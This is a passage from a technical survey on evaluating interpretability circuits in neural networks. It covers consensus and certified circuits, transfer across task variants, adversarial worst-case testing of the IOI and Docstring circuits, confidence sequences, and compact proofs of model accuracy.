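The conflict with Bayat Makou and colleagues may come partly from different standards for accepting a circuit. Mahale's rule rejected 78% of the settings under one metric but 0.3% under another, and a third of the accepted circuits had 10 edges. Many may have been too small to perform the task. In the Pythia study, every circuit in the models above 70 million parameters recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy at edge level. The two studies are compatible if different circuits are interchangeable only when each passes a strict faithfulness test. Nobody has checked this by applying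 such a test to Mahale's circuits.

### Consensus circuits

If single runs are unreliable, one can run discovery several times and keep the edges that recur. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this with attribution graphs. He starts with one graph for a prompt and prunes it with several combinations of thresholds. Each edge gets a stability score,

s(e) = (number of pruned versions that contain e) / (number of versions).

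An edge that survives in seven of nine versions scores 0.78. The strict consensus circuit keeps only edges that score 1. Parekh reports edges that score at least 0.5 but less than 1 as possible alternatives, and treats those below 0.5 as noise.

If the thresholds only get stricter from one version of the circuit to the next, each version contains the next one, and the consensus is just the smallest version. Parekh therefore combines loose node thresholds with strict edge thresholds, and vice versa.

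On short factual prompts in Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.2 (1B), the consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of edges found in at least one version. With nine versions, they kept 81% and 89% of the total edge strength in the full graphs. Parekh also copied activations from a prompt with a different answer into the consensus nodes. This moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes found in at least one version.

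The evidence that consensus beats simpler choices is mixed. Randomly chosen edges from the pruned versions kept at least as much strength as the consensus on 13 of 50 Gemma prompts, and the best single version, picked with hindsight, beat it on 44. Parekh's informal summary, *The Parliament in the Model*, describes keeping edges found in more than half of the runs while also varying the examples and the attribution method, but the paper's experiments varied only the pruning thresholds.

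Strict consensus can also discard too much. If two routes can each do a job, and some runs find one while others find the other, the consensus omits both. Something like this seems to have happened in Pythia-1.4b, where edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs and a majority vote. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also excludes components on which the vote is too close, as part of a formal stability guarantee.

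Agreement between runs also doesn't show that a circuit is right, because the runs can share an error. In the toy XOR model from the previous section, the cross-layer transcoder replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. Pruning its graph in nine ways would never recover the missing step, because the step isn't in the graph. Agreement across different discovery methods would be stronger evidence, but only against errors the methods don't share.

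### Circuit stability as a property of the model

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses "circuit stability" differently, to mean whether a model uses the same circuit for different parts of a task. Low stability in this sense may be a property of the model rather than a fault in the discovery method.

Sun gives every edge e an importance score c(e) instead of choosing which edges belong to a circuit. The score is the average change in a performance measure when that edge is ablated. Sun then divides a task into subtasks, computes the scores c_s for each subtask s, and compares subtasks using Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if two subtasks rank the edges in the same order. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average of ρ(c_s, c_s′) over pairs of subtasks s and s′ exceeds ε for every division of the task under consideration.

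For addition in Gemma 2 (2B), Sun made 64 subtasks by giving each of the two numbers between one and eight digits. Subtasks with correlations of at least 0.6 formed about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second, although order doesn't affect a sum. This suggested that the model would do better on one kind than the other, and it was generally more accurate with the longer number first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

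Sun also tested phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses doesn't change the answer. But the model used different circuits with and without parentheses, and adding them lowered its performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should treat the two forms differently. The model's circuits again differed, and its performance was steadier. Because low stability was a bad sign in the first case and a good sign in the second, researchers need to know how the task ought to work before they can use the measure to make predictions.

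In a third experiment, two larger models judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking them to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability. But the subtasks were random fifths of one dataset, so they did not differ in kind. Sun acknowledges that stability here in some sense measures how much the edge scores vary from sample to sample, which is close to what Méloux and colleagues measured by resampling prompts.

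## Performance on new and adversarial inputs

Stability tests show whether a method keeps finding the same circuit, but not whether that circuit still matches the full model on other kinds of prompts. Researchers test this by giving the circuit and the full model new inputs and comparing their outputs. The result depends on which inputs they choose and whether they report an average or look at the worst cases.

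### What an average can hide

Suppose two circuits have the same average KL divergence from the full model over 1,000 prompts, about 0.07. The first has a divergence of 0.07 on every prompt. The second has a divergence of 0.02 on 990 prompts and 5 on the other ten, which averages to (990 × 0.02 + 10 × 5)/1,000 ≈ 0.07. The second circuit describes the model better on 99% of prompts but very badly on the rest. If the ten bad prompts have something in common, the circuit may lack a component that matters only on prompts like those.

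A circuit can be tested on several kinds of new input. Held-out inputs come from the same templates as the discovery prompts, such as an IOI sentence with different names. Task variants keep the rule for finding the answer but change the wording, difficulty or subject matter, for instance by using "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. Adversarial inputs are those on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's, and researchers have to search for them.

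Even ordinary held-out inputs can reveal a circuit's flaws if researchers test it separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) did this for IOI in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of their 100,000 prompts, so its mistakes hardly affect an average. Under mean ablation, the published 26-head circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956. It chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong, or about 98.8% overall. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts while reproducing none of its mistakes.

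IOI circuits found by automated methods had the same problem. Under mean ablation, they reproduced only 11% to 42% of the model's mistakes, even though the methods selected circuits to match the model's outputs rather than the correct answers.

A circuit may match the model's mistakes less often than its correct answers simply because the mistakes tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. For IOI, the gap remained in every case. For science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, closeness explained much more of the gap. A circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all the model's correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of the mistakes.

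They then looked for parts that the published IOI circuit had left out. Adding 63 pairs of a head and a token position raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41%. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name reached 20%, so the improvement wasn't just a general bias towards wrong answers. The 63 additions more than tripled the circuit's size.

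Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to". When the researchers replaced this information with what the heads carry when the object is "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name for 107 of the 137 mistakes it had newly reproduced. The object plays no role in Wang and colleagues' explanation.

### Variants of the same task

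Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits transfer between variants of the same task. Let f(i, j) be the faithfulness score, on variant j, of the circuit found on variant i. The circuit from i fails to transfer to j if

f(j, j) − f(i, j) > ε,

where ε allows for chance. To set it, they repeatedly resampled each variant's test prompts and measured how much the score of an unchanged circuit moved. The median allowance was 0.056.

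| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in each box, such as "The cup is in box A, the hat is in box B", and the model must identify the object in a given box. Some of the largest failures came from changing which box the question was about. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more edges (a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76) than those for the first and eighth (0.41).

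When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, as when a circuit for adding three numbers can also add two, or the two may only partly overlap. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs with no transfer as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms.

The totals don't give a general failure rate, because entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs and a drop as small as six points can count as a failure. But the rule counts only shortfalls, so a circuit that scored 2 on a new variant would pass.

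Circuits for sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list, transferred every time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly found that copying circuits worked well on both rare and common words. The copying rule stays the same when the words change, but the model may need to find the answer in a different way when asked about the eighth box.

If a task can involve several mechanisms, a single circuit may contain more than one of them. Rai and colleagues tested this by running EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B with an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. Every circuit in the table has 5% of the model's edges.

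| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. It was mostly two circuits joined together, but one could not tell this from its high scores. Discovery doesn't always produce such a combination; with plain EAP, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

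Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. Score every edge's effect on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total effect.
3. Group prompts with similar sets, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find one circuit for each group.

When a dataset mixed two tasks, every group contained prompts from only one of them. The method also separated the prompts well for the seven pairs of variants with no transfer. But only four of those seven gave circuits that clearly covered different variants, and random grouping produced a visible boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

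Within a task, the researchers set the number of groups to the number of variants they had created, because the automatic choice split the data too finely. A researcher with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know that number. The grouping also relies on the same edge scores as circuit discovery, so errors in those scores could produce groups that don't correspond to mechanisms. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right given these results.

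### Searching for the worst inputs

Researchers can only build variants for the differences they think of. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, an early adversarial test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched the original tasks for inputs on which the circuits matched the model poorly. They tested the IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than circuits using resample ablation. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 test prompts with each of 1,000 prompts that supplied replacement values, which gave a million pairs. They calculated the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit for every pair and inspected the ten worst. They sampled the prompts randomly and did not optimise them, so worse inputs may exist.

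In the main test, any prompt could supply the replacement values. In a second test, the original prompt and the one supplying the replacement values had to match in the same way as in the original datasets. For IOI, the two prompts had to have the same place and object but different names.

| Circuit | Replacement values | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | Any prompt | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
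| IOI | Matched prompt | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any prompt | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched prompt | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | Any prompt | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than | Matched prompt | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With unmatched prompts, the circuits do poorly even on average. They do better on the matched test, but it shows more clearly how much worse than the average the worst case can be. The worst IOI divergence is 15 times the average on the matched test, compared with about three times on the unmatched test.

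The IOI sentences on which the circuit does worst look ordinary, such as one in which Justin gives Erica a kiss. Six of the ten worst unmatched pairs and seven of the ten worst matched pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, although these were only two of the eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The other four unmatched pairs all involved a basketball, so romance can't fully explain the failures. Zhang and colleagues later found that the object affects the model's choice of name, which makes it more plausible that context activates components outside the circuit.

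Much of the Docstring circuit's poor performance came from the replacement values. In seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs, these values came from the same prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the test prompt didn't contain it, so information about that argument must have reached the output through components outside the circuit.

Greater-Than held up best. In its worst unmatched case, the model had to complete a date range starting in 1694, and the replacement values came from a prompt about 1601. Few two-digit endings are higher than 94, while nearly all are higher than 01, so one would expect a large divergence. The circuit's most likely ending was still 95, the same as the model's.

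*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests replacement models with small adversarial changes to the input. In the worst-affected layer, minor changes cut the overlap between the original and new active features by 73%, and major ones by 95%. An auditor who relied on those features would see a very different explanation. But the underlying model may also process the altered input differently, in which case the features should change. Hadad and colleagues avoid searching for adversarial inputs by certifying circuits over whole ranges of inputs, which takes more computation.

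A correct explanation can also fail a worst-case test. In toy models that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, the noise from many unused circuits roughly cancels, but an adversary could ablate only the negative contributions, leaving the positive ones to add up. They therefore consider robustness to every possible ablation too strict a standard.

Wu and colleagues point out that a poor approximation of the model can also produce the right value on a single prompt by luck, so a circuit's score on that prompt can rise and fall repeatedly as edges are added. A pattern such as the kisses and necklaces is therefore better evidence than the single largest divergence.

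### Explanations that predict failures

An explanation gains credibility if it predicts that the full model will fail on some new input, and the model then does. The clearest example is the bracket-counting circuit from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The model must close a Python list with "]" if the list is flat and "]]" if it is nested. According to Leo Gao and colleagues, it does this in three steps:

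1. A detector becomes active on every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far.
3. A second head compares that average with a threshold, and promotes "]]" if the average is high enough.

The weakness is in step 2, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.075. (These numbers are invented.)

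| Text so far | Average | Predicted ending | Right ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat list: 1 bracket in 20 tokens | 0.05 | ] | ] |
| Nested list: 2 brackets in 20 tokens | 0.10 | ]] | ]] |
| Long nested list: 2 brackets in 40 tokens | 0.05 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with 2 stray brackets: 3 in 25 tokens | 0.12 | ]] | ] |

The unpruned model made both predicted mistakes. It closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and a code comment containing unmatched brackets made it close a flat list with two. The failures on long lists also varied with the strength of the signal that carries the average, as the explanation requires.

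Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. Leo Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness isn't limited to sparse models. But it also makes the long-list prediction weaker evidence for the circuit explanation, since someone could guess that long lists are harder without knowing the circuit. The link to the internal signal and the comment trick are stronger evidence, and the comment trick would be an odd thing to try without knowing about the average.

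The IOI explanation led to a similar prediction, which was wrong. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses test sentences that add a remark about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives away the drink. Both names now appear twice, so if the model discards every repeated name, it has none left. Under this explanation, a third mention of Mary should make the model perform even worse.

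| Mentions of Mary | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model got worse but still favoured "Mary", by roughly 89% to 11% when the prompt mentioned her twice. The circuit's performance hardly fell, which Nainani and colleagues traced to the ablation. In the full model, both repeated names can produce a signal marking them as repeats, and one S-Inhibition Head divides its attention between them. Evaluating the circuit cuts the paths from every name except the second "John". The only remaining signal points to the name that the model should avoid, so the circuit is very unlikely to choose the wrong name. Judged only by its accuracy, the circuit would appear to generalise very well. In 2026, Rai and colleagues included sentences like these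 among their IOI variants and found that only three of 21 IOI pairs transferred in both directions.

Knowing a mechanism can also help predict whether a particular answer is right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. For indirect object identification (IOI), the relevant internal variable is whether the answer is the first or second name. They copied this variable from a new prompt into several prompts that the model was known to answer correctly. If the model then named the person in the copied position, they predicted that its answer to the new prompt was right.

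With names from another language, this prediction had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. The method performed best on eight of ten kinds of altered prompts, drawn from five tasks. Its advantage was smaller on general-knowledge questions, where researchers know little about the mechanism. The prediction also requires running the model on the prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer, whereas researchers learned from the bracket circuit in advance what sort of input to try.

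Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, make a coarser prediction about which of several image classifiers will be most accurate on a new style of picture. Their score is high if a model's circuit for each class, such as "dog", stays similar between styles and distinct from the circuits for other classes. Over 48 models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar styles was 0.88, while the best of three measures that compare activations reached 0.58. This suggests that circuits contain useful information about generalisation, but it doesn't test whether any one circuit is right.

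### Which failures count against a circuit

A disagreement between circuit and model counts against a claim only if the claim covers that behavior. Wang and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, not why it expects a name at all. In eight of the ten worst unmatched IOI cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, the circuit's top answer was "them", which the claim doesn't cover. In all ten of the worst matched cases, the circuit chose the giver's name while the model chose correctly. These failures fall within the claim, and they occurred on the kind of sentence Wang and colleagues originally studied.

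A failure may also refute only part of an explanation. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the sentences with extra mentions of Mary, they found all the original heads again, along with some new connections. The failure on those sentences therefore refuted the rule "discard the repeated name" but not the list of heads. Similarly, the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 in entity binding means the circuit can't be called the model's entity-binding circuit, though it may still explain how the model answers questions about the first box.

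A circuit explanation should reproduce the model's failures as well as its successes. If both the model and the circuit fail on a long list, for example, the explanation has passed a test. If only the circuit fails, it has left something out or follows a rule the model doesn't use, as some of the pruned circuits that Drori examined do. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails is just as wrong about the model.

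These tests work only if researchers state beforehand which prompts and outputs the explanation covers and whether it is a claim about components or an algorithm. Otherwise, they can defend any circuit by later excluding the inputs on which it failed. For example, someone could restrict the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit to sentences without kisses or necklaces, even though the explanation includes no reason why the object being given should matter.

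## Proofs and statistical guarantees

Testing a circuit on more inputs can reveal failures but can't rule them out on untested inputs, so some researchers look for guarantees. Depending on the method, a guarantee may cover every input in a region, every small change to the dataset, every point at which a researcher might stop testing, or every input the model can receive. A circuit can have one of these guarantees without the others.

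### Certifying a circuit over a region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues use neural network verifiers, programs that normally check whether small changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of an unacceptable output, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces one.

Let f_G(x) be the full model's output on input x, and f_C(x | α) the circuit's output when everything outside it has the values α. Hadad and colleagues define two kinds of robustness, with δ as the largest difference they will accept:

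- A circuit is input-robust if ‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within a set distance of the reference inputs. The replacement values α stay fixed.
- A circuit is patching-robust if ‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every reference input x and every α that the full model can produce on inputs from a given region.

Input robustness means that the circuit explanation still holds when the image changes slightly, and patching robustness means that it still holds when different replacement values are used. The choice of replacement values had a large effect on the IOI scores.

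A verifier examines one network at a time, but both definitions compare two. Hadad and colleagues solve this with a paired ("siamese") encoding. For input robustness:

1. Copy the circuit, and fix everything outside it in the copy at α.
2. Join the copy and the full model into one network with a shared input and two sets of outputs.
3. Ask the verifier to prove that no input in the region makes the two sets of outputs differ by more than δ.

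For patching robustness, the copy runs on a reference image while the full model runs on any image in the region. The full model's activations fill in the parts missing from the copy.

They then ran two versions of the same search, which removes one component at a time. The sampling version removed a component if the circuit still matched the model on sampled images. The certified version removed a component only if the verifier could prove input robustness without it. The table gives averages over 100 circuits per dataset. Sizes are in neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and in convolutional filters for the other datasets.

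| Dataset | Sampling: size | Sampling: share robust | Sampling: time | Certified: size | Certified: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

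The certified circuits were all robust because the search rejected any that weren't, yet they had only 2% to 26% more components than uncertified ones. For patching, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust, as were all the certified circuits, which were about the same size. Finding a certified circuit took up to 90 minutes, compared with less than a second for an uncertified one.

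These guarantees cover small regions around chosen images, so a circuit certified on one set of traffic signs could still fail on a new sign. Verifiers usually save time by using bounds wider than the network's true range of outputs, so a proof can fail even when no counterexample exists.

### Certifying the choice of components

*Certified Circuits*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, addresses the instability of discovery itself. The method works with any discovery algorithm:

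1. Delete each example in the dataset with probability p_del.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments), and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
4. Certify a component as "in" if it appears with a probability above a threshold τ, and as "out" if it is absent with a probability above τ. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

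The true probabilities are unknown, so step 4 uses statistical tests on the counts, with a correction for testing many components at once. The results hold with 99.9% confidence.

A certified decision survives up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋.

To derive the formula, suppose someone changes r examples. A run deletes all of them with probability p_del^r, in which case it uses only unchanged data. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p_del^r. A component that started with a share of more than τ keeps its majority if τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ ½, and solving for r gives the formula.

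With τ = 0.8 and p_del = 0.9, log 0.7 / log 0.9 ≈ 3.39, so r = 3. Three changes can lower the share by at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, from 0.8 to 0.529. A fourth could lower it to 0.456, which is no longer a majority.

The argument shows only that a majority is preserved, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the certified circuit stays unchanged. In this example, a component whose share fell to 0.529 would be below the 0.8 threshold, so the method would abstain and drop it if rerun on the changed data. The proof does show that no component can switch from certified "in" to certified "out", or the other way round.

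Anani and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-101, an image classifier, with a separate circuit for each class. They found the circuits using standard ImageNet photographs and also tested them on less familiar images. An "ordinary" circuit is one that the same discovery algorithm finds without certification, and circuit sizes are given as shares of the candidate components.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Ordinary size | Certified size |
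| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Blurred | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| Unusual poses and settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |

A third of the network can be far more accurate than the whole because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. A circuit that is right 94% of the time when the model is right 7% of the time on the same images also describes the model poorly, for the same reason as the IOI circuits that outscore GPT-2. Each row of the table also shows the circuit size that gave the best accuracy.

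The improvement was much smaller in other settings. With a different component-scoring method, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81% to 82%. On a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points. In GPT-2 small, certified and ordinary EAP-IG circuits both got every IOI prompt right, but the certified ones needed 13% of the edges instead of 30%. On a harder version of the task with distracting clauses added, the certified circuit scored 91% and the ordinary one 85%.

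The radius was only 1 for the image circuits, but 8 to 59 for the language ones. The largest radii come from deleting each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and none at all in 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of runs. An edge that wins more than 85% of the votes must therefore win some in runs without any data. Either those votes carry no information about the task, or the procedure handled empty runs in a way that the formula doesn't cover.

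As with consensus circuits, agreement between runs doesn't show that a circuit is right. If an algorithm ignored the data and always returned the first ten attention heads, those heads would win every vote, and the method would certify them with the same radius as a correct circuit. The certificate only rules out that a component was included because of a few particular examples.

### Bounds that allow for stopping early

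A faithfulness score from 2,000 prompts estimates the average over all prompts of that kind. An ordinary confidence interval shows how far off the estimate may be, but only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. A researcher who checks the interval every 100 prompts and stops once it lies above 0.90 has many chances to stop when the interval is too high by luck.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces ordinary intervals with confidence sequences. If θ is the true average and C_n the interval after n tests, then

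P(θ is in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the intervals misses the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time.

The simplest sequence works for any score between 0 and 1. It divides the permitted error δ among all sample sizes, giving size n a share of δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²), so that the shares sum to δ. The interval extends √(log(2/δ_n)/(2n)) on each side of the estimate. After 2,000 tests, that is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size.

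A second construction gives much narrower intervals when scores vary little. For each candidate average m, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After n tests, the capital is

K_n(m) = Π (1 + λ_t(Y_t − m)),

where Y_t is the score on test t and λ_t is a stake chosen before seeing it. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. So a researcher can reject any m against which the gambler's capital reaches 20. Suppose every score is 0.97 and the stake is always 0.5. Against m = 0.90, the capital grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 1.035 per test and passes 20 after 88 tests.

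Asiaee applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small. The experiment restored the clean outputs of a circuit's heads in a corrupted run and measured the fraction of the logit difference that was recovered, clipped to between 0 and 1.

| Heads in circuit | Estimated recovery | Tests to certify 0.90 | Tests to certify 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
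| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the simpler sequence, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 tests to certify 0.90 and didn't reach 0.95 within 2,000.

These bounds make the recovery score trustworthy, but the score may not measure what a researcher cares about. Restoring three Name Mover Heads is enough to certify a recovery of 0.95, yet nobody would accept those heads alone as an explanation of IOI. Their clean outputs already contain what earlier heads computed, so restoring them recovers the answer without showing how the model found it. Capping scores at 1 also hides whether a circuit overshoots.

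The bound also applies only to the interventions used. In a digit classifier, Asiaee reduced a layer of 512 units to the 256 whose activity varied most, then swapped units' values between images in both the original and the reduced network. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The reduced network therefore meets a 90% agreement standard at the lower swap rate but not at the higher one.

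A researcher may want to concentrate on interventions that seem to cause failures. Asiaee allows this by weighting each result by the intervention's probability in the original plan divided by its probability in the new one, so results count for less when they come from interventions the new plan makes more likely. This helps to find failures, but in one test it raised the number of samples needed to certify a good reduced network from 64 to 131.

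The same method can compare two circuits by testing both on the same prompts and interventions and bounding the difference. This would help with near-ties like those that made Geng and colleagues' misranking rates hard to interpret. Picking the best of 20 circuits also requires stricter bounds, for instance with δ divided by 20, because the chosen circuit may have scored best by chance.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

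These guarantees don't require knowing what a circuit's parts do, whereas a compact proof uses the proposed algorithm. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all its possible inputs. Running the model on every input always gives the exact accuracy, but the resulting proof is extremely long. Researchers who understand how the model works should be able to skip most of those runs and still prove a high accuracy. The length of the proof and the tightness of the bound together measure how good the explanation is.

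Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP block, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. To avoid running them all, Gross and colleagues proved that such a model handles a sequence correctly if it handles certain simpler ones correctly. For the sequence 50, 12, 31, 7, it is enough to check sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and one of the others, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. Many sequences share the same simpler ones, and the calculations for them overlap.

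Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, since attention depends mostly on a number's size, a proof can group all small enough numbers together and assume the worst about them. In general, the proof replaces whatever the explanation doesn't cover with the value that would lower the model's performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
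| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input. The last two rows show a weakness of the measure. They use the same models and explanation, but the bound halves when the mathematics is less clever, so a low bound can result from the proof rather than the explanation.

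There is also some evidence that better explanations give tighter bounds. For the shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues approximated attention as depending only on a number's size. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for models that fit this approximation better, but even for the proof type with the clearest trend, the fit explained only about 40% of the variation.

The main obstacle is unexplained noise. Suppose one component's error is +1 on even numbers and −1 on odd ones, and another component's error is the opposite. The errors always cancel, but a proof that bounds each component separately has to allow for a total error of 2. In the models Gross and colleagues studied, attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. A simple approximation of the product has a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the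 worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. One option they suggest is to replace worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

### What later proofs found

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks take two ways of rearranging five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. One earlier paper had explained such networks using cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a more detailed explanation and tested both in the same way:

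1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each input, find a lower bound on the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Find an upper bound on how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised one's.
4. Count the input as proved correct if the margin is larger than the difference.

Over 100 networks, the new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%. The bound was near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that 45% departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires. For the remaining 55%, the average bound was 91.7%. The failed proofs had therefore identified networks that the researchers didn't yet understand. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running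 every input.

The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network, although earlier researchers had supported it with causal interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it. This is a strong argument for requiring more evidence than interventions. But Wu and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the 0%, since the coset explanation includes true observations and their proof may have been too pessimistic about the rest. A poor bound is therefore much weaker evidence against an explanation than a tight bound is for it.

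Gross and colleagues' transformers had no MLP blocks, which are harder to handle because their neurons respond nonlinearly. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that the MLP in a network trained on clock-style addition approximately computes an integral, with each neuron contributing one piece. The paper used this to bound the MLP's error in time proportional to its parameter count, without running the MLP on every input.

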